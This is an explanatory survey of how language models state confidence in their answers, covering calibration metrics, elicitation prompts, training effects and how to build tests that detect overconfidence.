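# Calibration of verbalised confidence in language models and the effect of fine-tuning data order

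## What verbalised confidence is and when it is calibrated

Verbalised confidence is the probability, or the phrase expressing certainty, that a language model writes when someone asks how sure it is of an answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might write "Canberra" and then "90% sure". The answer is right, but it takes many answers to tell whether 90% was the right figure to give. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are then right, as are six in ten of those it gives at 60%. When mean confidence is higher than accuracy, the difference is the model's overconfidence.

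The "90" is text that the model produces the same way it produces "Canberra", by predicting what comes next, and nothing in that mechanism ties the number to the model's record of right and wrong answers. Yet the number is often all a reader has to go on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and downstream software see only the generated text, not the probabilities behind it. They also checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they offer this check as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

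### Calibration and discrimination

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. However, its stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for both.

This model lacks discrimination, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always writes 70% scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Another model, also 70% accurate, might write 99% beside every right answer and 98% beside every wrong one. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1, and a user who knew the pattern could identify every error. But its mean confidence would be 98.7%, so it would be overconfident by almost 29 points.

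Writers with a background in psychology call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) uses the term for both people and models, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also uses it.

Discrimination and calibration are also only weakly related in real models. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, scored 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They measured discrimination by AUROC and calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The rank correlation between the two scores was low, and close to zero where the confidence came from hedging words such as "probably".

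Poor calibration is easier to correct without changing the model than poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the models' raw stated confidence was poorly calibrated, but isotonic calibration cut its ECE to between 0.005 and 0.032. Isotonic calibration fits a non-decreasing curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy. The curve can map two confidence levels to the same value, but it cannot reverse their order. It can therefore lower an inflated 95% to an accurate 70%, but it can do almost nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both the same confidence.

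### Three confidence signals

Stated confidence, which may be a number or a phrase, is one of three commonly used confidence signals. Tao and colleagues class hedging language as a verbal signal and have a second model score it, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class hedging and refusals separately, as behaviour.

Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the words of an answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

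p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low values regardless of their quality, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

Consistency is the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer. If a model answers the same question 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and 40 replies name Canberra, its consistency is 80%. When replies are free text, somebody has to decide which ones count as the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a strong language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same.

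That grouping matters because token probability is the probability of a particular wording. If a model can phrase a correct claim in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even though the model almost always makes the claim. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain that they wanted a different signal because a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is expressing confidence about the vaccine, not about the sentence.

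### The first studies

Early work on language model calibration dealt with token probabilities. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found their probabilities badly calibrated. Two studies from 2022 shaped most later research.

Lin and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state a confidence after its answer, using CalibratedMath, a test suite with 21 kinds of arithmetic task. The training data had about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with GPT-3's own answer, right or wrong, and labelled with GPT-3's actual accuracy on questions of that type. The labels were crude, because an easy product such as 10 × 10 would get a low figure if GPT-3 failed most products of two-digit numbers. The researchers then tested the model on two sets of unfamiliar questions, one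 with questions that have several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208") and the other with multiplication and division.

Which signal was better calibrated depended on the task. On the questions with several answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.4 points for stated confidence and 33.7 for the token probability of the answer. On multiplication and division, the gaps were 19.0 and 9.4 points. The comparison is not quite even, because only the stated confidence was trained. Even with training, stated confidence did worse on multiplication and division than a single constant confidence carried over from the training set, which had a gap of 8.5 points.

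Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 had learned more than a rule of thumb about difficulty, such as "large numbers, low confidence". A simple statistical model using the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3 on both sets, though on the questions with several answers its mean squared error was nearly the same (29.7 against GPT-3's 29.0). Better support is that GPT-3 without fine-tuning, given 50 solved examples in the prompt, came close to the calibration of the fine-tuned model. This suggests that GPT-3 had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training.

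In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. For open questions, they introduced P(True). The model proposes an answer, then a second prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is true or false. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to "True". P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but calibration improved with twenty examples. They also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly, and called this P(IK), for "I know". It was well calibrated on trivia, which they had trained it on, but often badly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story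 completion.

This paper's main results concern token probabilities and a trained predictor, though people often cite it as evidence that models can say how sure they are. In early experiments, the model also wrote its confidence as a percentage from 0% to 100%, but this brought no major gain and the later work didn't use it.

### One answer, several confidences

Later comparisons have made it harder to say that one signal is simply better than another. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 settings in total. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. This change made the same answers look underconfident in most settings or overconfident in all of them. After the question alone, the mean token probability was 0.149 and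 fell below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. After the original prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence, it was 0.732 and exceeded accuracy in all 20.

Token probability also became better at ranking answers, with its average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, while the average for stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only switches that the error margins support. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A claim that a model is better calibrated "in its probabilities" than "in its words" therefore means little without the prompt used to obtain each figure.

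Agreement among a model's samples can overstate or understate how likely its answer is to be right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of the largest model's samples gave the same answer on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite problem in school mathematics, with models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The most frequent answer was almost always right, but only a weak majority of samples gave it.

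Ding also compared the signals using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. ECE was 0.30 for consistency, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). Only 39 of the 50 stated confidences were counted, because the rest were not in a readable form. No signal was clearly better calibrated than the others, given the small sample and wide margins.

### The stages of training

A model's stated confidence depends on its training, which runs through several stages.

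*Pre-training* is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why base models, which have only been pre-trained, tend to be calibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving some probability to other answers whenever its top answer stands at 70%. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then argue, with partial proofs, that pre-training leaves few easy improvements of this kind when the model can predict the spread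 of its own answers before it writes the first token. Their experiments fit this argument, since nearly all the base models that answered directly, without written reasoning, were well calibrated. This kind of calibration is based on how consistently a model gives the same answer, so it does not imply that a base model will write accurate percentages.

*Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers collect prompts with the responses they want, and the model learns to predict those responses, so it learns to sound certain if they do.

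*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) replaces the fixed target with a reward. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and training makes responses that it scores highly more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

In *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, a program determines the reward by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or by running the model's code against tests. The same answer earns the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence, unless the developers also score the confidence.

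Studies disagree about how post-training, which is all training after pre-training, affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. Consistency was fairly well calibrated in the base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning, but markedly worse in the version with DPO added. Kadavath and colleagues found that RLHF had distorted their models' token probabilities, but that raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely corrected this on three different tests. Tao and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than their base versions, on token probability and both verbal signals. Part of the gain in the verbal signals may only reflect better instruction-following, since base models have not been trained to answer requests for their confidence, but that would not explain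 the gain in token probability.

### Rules, cases and the order of data

Fine-tuning data can teach the same thing in different forms. Take an invented rule: a warehouse sends parcels with even numbers by sea and parcels with odd numbers by air. An inductive example shows cases and leaves the rule to be inferred:

> Parcel 418 went by sea. Parcel 73 went by air. Parcel 260 went by sea. Parcel 592 will go by sea.

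A deductive example states the rule and applies it to a case:

> Parcels with even numbers go by sea and parcels with odd numbers by air. Parcel 592 has an even number, so it will go by sea.

Both examples end in the same answer but justify different levels of confidence. The first three parcels in the inductive example also fit the rule that numbers from 100 to 500 go by sea and all others by air, which would send parcel 592 by air. Someone who had seen only those three cases would therefore have reason to hedge about parcel 592, whereas someone given the deductive example would not.

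The order in which a model meets such items could matter because training changes the model step by step. After each item, or each small batch of items, the training program adjusts the model's parameters θ:

θ (new) = θ (old) − η × gradient of the loss on this item at θ (old)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient depends on the parameters, which earlier items have already changed, so training on the same data in a different order can produce different final parameters.

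A crude numerical example shows the effect. Suppose a model starts by writing 50% for some kind of question, and each training item moves that figure a tenth of the way towards the confidence shown in the item. Ten rule items written with 100% confidence, followed by ten case items written with 60%, leave the model at 68%. The same items leave it at 85% if the cases come first, and at 75% if the two kinds alternate, starting with a rule.

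In real training, developers usually shuffle their data and may pass over it several times. They often lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the effect of the last items. A large model can also learn to treat two kinds of question differently, whereas the model in the arithmetic example uses one number for all questions. The arithmetic shows that order can change stated confidence, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in practice, and by how much.

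## How to ask a model for its confidence

To measure how training changed a model's stated confidence, a tester has to ask for it in the same way before and after training. Small changes in the request can move the stated figure by ten or twenty points even when the answer stays the same, and a tester could mistake that shift for an effect of training.

### What the number refers to

When a model writes "80%", the figure could be the chance that one particular answer is right, or the share of its attempts at the question that would be right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call a match with the first quantity response calibration and a match with the second capability calibration. The two quantities differ because a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

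Yang and colleagues measure both with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and its target. For response calibration the target is 1 if the sampled answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For capability calibration it is μ, the model's success rate on that question over many samples. If the model states one confidence per question, whatever answer it then gives, the two scores are related as follows:

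capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − mean of μ(1 − μ)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 samples and states 60% every time. Its capability error is zero because its stated confidence equals its success rate. Its response error is 0.4² = 0.16 on each right answer and 0.6² = 0.36 on each wrong one. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, all of it from randomness in the answers. But overconfidence is the same on average under both readings, because the expected accuracy of one sampled answer per question equals the mean success rate.

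Yang and colleagues took 100 samples per question to estimate μ, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way when the success rate is near 50%. They asked three open models to estimate, before answering, how likely they were to get each question right. On all seven question sets, gpt-oss-20b's estimates had a lower Brier score than random numbers between 0 and 1. Qwen3-8B's estimates did worse than random numbers on three sets, including SimpleQA, where it answered only 3% of the hard factual questions correctly.

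A reader deciding whether to trust a particular answer needs the probability that this answer is correct. The probability that the model will get the question right on a new attempt is more useful for deciding whether to pass the question to a stronger model, or how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

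### Numbers, phrases and scales

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared several formats for asking a model its confidence. It tested five models trained with human feedback: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. It used questions from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In one format the model wrote a probability from 0.0 to 1.0, and in another it chose from a list of phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

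Testers have to convert phrases into numbers before scoring them. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions, one using values from a survey of 123 people and the other using each phrase's measured accuracy on separate questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the ECE was 0.350 for numbers, 0.241 for phrases with the survey values and 0.082 for phrases with the measured accuracies. Using measured accuracies gives phrases an unfair advantage, because the conversion itself corrects the model's overconfidence, and a tester could correct numbers in the same way. On TriviaQA, numbers did better than phrases under either conversion (0.024 against 0.051 and 0.056). Numbers are the simpler default for testing overconfidence because the result doesn't depend on a conversion table.

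Less evidence exists on whether to use a scale of 0 to 1 or one of 0 to 100. Kim and Kang repeated their comparison of stated confidence and token probability with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and their main result held, but they did not set out to show which scale gives better calibrated figures.

In the check, Llama-3-8B left out the required label so often that only 26% of its replies were usable, compared with at least 99% for every other model. Replies can also be ambiguous, since a bare "1" means certainty on a 0–1 scale but 1% on a 0–100 scale. Testers should name the scale in the prompt, reject replies that don't fit it and report how many they rejected.

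### Models that use only a few numbers

Models tend to state their confidence in the same few round figures. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews by sentiment. More than half of its replies were exactly 95%. With so many ties, the stated confidence does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

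Their remedy is to weight the stated digits by their token probabilities. When a model writes "95", it has also assigned some probability to "90", "60" and every other number it could have written. A simple way to use this information is to take the mean of the possible values v, each weighted by its probability:

weighted confidence = Σ v × p(v)

Suppose a model writes 95 as its confidence for each of two reviews. For the first, it gave 95 a probability of 0.70, 90 a probability of 0.20 and 60 a probability of 0.10, so the weighted confidence is 90.5. For the second, the probabilities were 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, so the weighted confidence is 83.25. The weighted confidence therefore ranks the first review above the second, even though the model wrote the same number for both. If the model's vocabulary splits "95" into two tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities to get the probability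 of 95.

Merdjanovska and colleagues report that weighting improved the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 2.3 points over plain stated confidence, without extra computation. This curve shows how accuracy rises as a user discards the least confident answers, so the gain is in discrimination and does not show better calibration. The method also needs access to token probabilities, and its output combines two signals, so researchers should not label it simply as verbalised confidence.

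### Before, with or after the answer

Tian and colleagues compared asking for an answer and its probability in one reply with asking for the probability in a second message. GPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked for a single guess, was better calibrated with the one-reply format on all three question sets. Its ECE was 0.068 with one reply and 0.131 with two messages on TriviaQA, 0.234 and 0.340 on SciQ, and 0.389 and 0.431 on TruthfulQA.

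The tester can also use answer-free elicitation, asking for the model's confidence in one prompt and its answer in another. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tried this on three models from 2024. They showed each model ten multiple-choice science questions at a time and asked only how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10. They then asked for the answers separately.

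Xu and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups by subject and level, from high-school biology to the graduate-level questions of GPQA. Averaged over these groups, ECE fell from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama 3 70B, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. The averages for the last two models are calculated from the paper's results for each group, because its column of averages appears to swap them. The higher figure for each model is for a prompt that requests each answer together with its confidence. A closer comparison is a prompt that also covers ten questions but requests the answers and the count together. Its average ECEs were 24.7, 38.7 and 17.9 points for the same models, so separating the two requests still reduced the error in all three.

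The benefit was greatest on hard questions, where overconfidence was greatest. For GPT-4o on expert chemistry, ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points. For Llama 3 70B on college biology, which it answered with 90% accuracy, ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points because its stated confidence was now too low. A single count for ten questions also doesn't identify which ones the model is likely to get wrong. To find that out, a tester has to ask about one question at a time, as Yang and colleagues did.

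### Whose answer the model is judging

When a tester asks for confidence in a second message, the answer is normally in the model's own earlier message. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this affects the stated confidence. They showed a model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and once in the user's message.

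The experiment used six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. It elicited confidence in three ways: as P(True), as a percentage and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", scored at evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The questions came from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer in every case. The table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

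| Elicitation method | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 19.5 | 9.4 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 13.5 | 10.9 |

The paper's summary puts the effect at up to 26%, which corresponds to the average for phrases on MMLU. Individual models varied a lot in that setting, with a difference of 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B but only 2.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. In a further check on GPT-5.2, a closed model, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods.

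As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for the confidence there. On MMLU, this cut average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. The 0.240 for phrases is lower than the base models' 0.340.

The MMLU result has several limitations. The researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn, so the models had not chosen most of the answers that appeared as their own. Because three of the four options are wrong, lowering confidence in every option will improve ECE. The models' confidence also did not clearly separate right options from wrong ones. In addition, one prompt referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", so the prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. On GSM8K, where the models judged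 single answers instead of lists of options, the remedy still lowered average ECE by 8.0 to 14.2 points. It seems to be a good way to reduce overconfidence, but there is much less evidence that it helps a user find the errors.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. Part of the effect may not depend on apparent authorship. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the model's reply without stating who had written them, and had the model add only the probability. On questions a model had got wrong, its own wrong answer received 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Whatever led the model to produce its answer may also have raised its confidence in that answer.

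The same experiment showed that stated confidence can depend only weakly on whether the answer is right. The dataset's reference answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 46% of pairs the two received the same figure. Results like this are one reason some researchers train models to ground their confidence in the answer. Spelling mattered more than correctness; where TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of an answer, the main form received 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative, though both were right. Testers should therefore copy the model's answer exactly.

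### Guesses, reasoning and examples

The tester can ask the model for several guesses, each with its own probability, and keep the one it rates most probable. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, this reduced overconfidence most where overconfidence was greatest. On SciQ, GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.140 with two and 0.056 with four. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, its ECE rose from 0.024 with one guess to 0.041 with four.

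Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives to their first answer. A simpler explanation is that the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 100%, and a model that writes them side by side may keep to that limit better than one that judges each answer alone. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the answer in the assistant's message and asked about the four MMLU options separately, the confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method.

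There is little evidence on whether reasoning before answering improves calibration, and most of it is old. Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write out its reasoning and an answer, then asked for a probability in a second message. ECE was slightly lower than in the two-message format without reasoning (0.110 against 0.131 on TriviaQA, for example). But on all three datasets, ECE was higher than when the model gave its answer and probability in one reply. Tian and colleagues concluded that reasoning did not help.

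That result comes from a 2023 model that was instructed to reason, and it may not apply to models trained to reason at length. Yang and colleagues got the best stated confidence from gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, and ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to reasoning. The prompt also told every model to reason about its uncertainty first, so the study has no comparison without that instruction.

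Solved examples in the prompt have mixed effects as well. Yang and colleagues added three examples from each set's training questions. The Brier score improved slightly for all three models on GSM8K and got worse for all three on TriviaQA:

| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.2717 | 0.2802 |
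| Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.2459 | 0.2724 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.1204 | 0.1217 |

Most of these changes are small. The earlier studies in which examples helped used many more of them, with fifty in the GPT-3 arithmetic study and twenty for P(True). They also used older models, and the P(True) study measured a different signal. In a study of fine-tuning, the confidence levels in the examples may also influence the figures that the tester wants to measure, so it is safer to start without examples.

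### A prompt to start from

The following prompt asks for the chance that one particular answer is right. The words in capitals stand for the tester's own text.

> Below is a question with a proposed answer. The answer may be right or wrong.
>
> Question: QUESTION
>
> Proposed answer: ANSWER
>
> What is the probability that the proposed answer is correct? Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainly wrong and 100 means certainly right. Write nothing else.

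The tester first asks the model the question normally, then pastes its answer into this prompt and sends the prompt in a new conversation. This puts the answer in the user's message, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend. To ask about the model's success rate on the question instead, the tester deletes the line with the proposed answer, adapts the opening, and replaces the final question with "If you answered this question 100 separate times, how many of your answers would be correct?" This version also works as answer-free elicitation for single questions.

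The prompt gives the model no role. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, although their accuracy was similar. Some evidence supports the individual choices in the prompt, but the exact wording is only a starting point. A tester should first try the prompt on a few dozen questions to check that the model follows the format and gives more than two or three different confidence values. A base model may need a different layout.

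### Comparisons with token probabilities

Tian and colleagues compared the stated confidence of models trained with human feedback with the consistency of their answers over ten samples, not with token probabilities, which were unavailable for most of the models because they were closed. Many later papers nevertheless cite the work for the finding that such models are better calibrated in what they state than in their underlying probabilities. GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for consistency, but Claude 1's ECE on SciQ was higher for stated confidence (0.265 against 0.216), at least with a single guess.

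Later work suggests the finding is much less general. Kim and Kang used the same prompt, with its 0.0 to 1.0 scale, on five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433, while token probability had an average ECE of 0.309 measured after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. This does not quite reverse the 2023 result, because the models and the grading were different. Tian and colleagues used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the reference, while Kim and Kang compared the text. A stricter comparison lowers measured accuracy, which makes an overconfident signal look worse.

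Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar pattern. On MMLU in the normal chat format, average ECE was about 0.22 for the token probabilities of the answer letters and 0.61 for stated percentages. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because the letters' probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, while the stated percentages can.

Kim and Kang found that the better signal can switch between two prompts even when neither mentions confidence. One prompt gave only the question, and the other also told the model to give a short guess and nothing else. The better-calibrated signal differed between these prompts in 4 of 20 settings, and the better-ranking signal in 3. Describing a baseline only as "the token probability without a confidence request" therefore leaves out prompt wording that can change the result.

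The rule for marking answers correct can have a similar effect. Requiring an exact match with the reference changed the ECE difference between stated confidence and token probability by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question, but by only 0.005 when it came from the original prompt. Accuracy fell under the stricter rule, which brought it closer to the low token probabilities from the bare question and further from stated confidence. With the original prompt, both signals were above accuracy, so their errors grew by about the same amount.

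Kim and Kang recommend that researchers publish the full prompts, including the chat template, the decoding settings, the exact answer they scored, the rule for marking it right and the way they combined token probabilities. They also recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. Decoding settings can affect stated confidence. When Yang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature of gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25, its accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, but the Brier score of its stated confidence worsened from 0.120 to 0.186.

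## How to build a test that detects overconfidence

The same model can look overconfident or underconfident depending on the test questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 3 reading-comprehension questions from the SAT (the American college entrance test) and logic puzzles from the LSAT (the law school entrance test). Its average stated confidence was about 67% on both, but it answered 88% of the reading questions correctly and only 29% of the puzzles. It was therefore underconfident by 21 points on the reading questions and overconfident by 38 on the puzzles.

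### What the questions need

The questions should range from easy to hard for the model under test. A model that answers 97% of a set correctly can't be overconfident by more than three points, whatever confidence it states. If it answers only 5% correctly, almost any stated confidence will be too high. The same questions can be easy for one model and hard for another. Of the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, four answered 95% to 97% of the LSAT puzzles correctly, while the other seven answered 29% to 45% correctly.

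Changes in accuracy can also mislead a tester who compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 70%, and its mean stated confidence is 80% both times. Its overconfidence falls from 20 percentage points to 10, although its stated confidence is unchanged. Testers should therefore report accuracy and mean confidence as well as the difference between them.

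The test needs questions whose answers are beyond dispute, because mistakes in the answer key can make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and states 90% confidence each time, but the key is wrong for 5% of the questions. Its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, so it appears overconfident by four percentage points.

Flawed questions can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a likely example in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. They used a program to generate 10,000 yes/no questions, then chose 2,000 for a comparison with people and checked by hand that these were unambiguous. OpenAI's o1 answered 73% of the full set correctly and 81% of the checked questions, which cut its overconfidence from 22 points to 15. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from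 63% to 68%, but the three weaker models gained a point at most. The full set probably contained flawed questions, which counted as errors even when a good model answered sensibly. If the checked questions had just been easier, the weaker models would probably have improved too.

The model should not have seen the answers in training. Memorised answers raise accuracy on the test above what the model would achieve on new questions, and this can hide overconfidence. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid the problem:

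- ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, wrote 200 new questions and kept them private, though this also prevents other researchers from checking them.
- Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked about events that had not happened yet, such as American football games and the Oscars. They also used unpublished facts about a university, such as the average grades of its sports teams.
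- Sun and colleagues combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, using logical rules. If a person is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, for example, the person is in Japan. The models had probably seen many of the facts before, but not the questions.

Finally, the test should include questions whose answers the model can't know. Without them, it can't show whether the model lowers its confidence when it has no relevant knowledge. Confidence Bench includes a question about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. With four options and no useful clue, the right confidence is 25%. If a question has no true answer, for example because it rests on a false premise, any confidence in a specific answer is too high. Testers should report results on these questions separately, because adding more of them raises the average overconfidence of any model that answers them confidently.

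The test also needs enough questions. In Sun and colleagues' results, the difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) had a standard deviation of about 0.47 for most models. With that much variation, the margin of error on mean overconfidence is about 13 points for 50 questions, 6.5 for 200 and 2 for 2,000. Running the same questions again reduces this margin only slightly if the model mostly repeats its answers.

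### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analyses. They tested five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). On most sets, the models wrote brief reasoning, an answer and a probability from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the eleven models, calculated from the paper's results for each one.

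| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 |
| BoolQ | True/false trivia | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 |
| SciQ | School science | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 |

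The models were overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the two easiest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. Xu and colleagues had also found that models were most overconfident on hard questions.

The paper reports an overall confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, which is a nine-point gap in the direction of overconfidence. Averaging its results for the separate datasets, with every question weighted equally, gives lower figures of about 81% and 72% but the same gap. Weighting each dataset equally instead gives a gap of seven points. The overall gap therefore depends on the mix of questions, 40% of which come from BoolQ.

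HaluEval differs from the other sets because its "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were right, which the researchers fixed in advance. The prompt also described these answers as the models' own, which can raise stated confidence, as the experiments on answer ownership showed.

The researchers' exclusions may also have affected the results. They kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 LSAT puzzles. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Dropping these can make a model look more confident than it was. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead counted every unusable reply as a random guess at 25% confidence. This keeps the question in the test but credits the model with a well-calibrated guess that it never made.

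### How LifeEval sets difficulty

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them can't show that difficulty causes the change in overconfidence. Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question describes a person by sex and the age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death, then states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

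The researchers calculated the true probability from US Social Security life tables. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is:

P(correct) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

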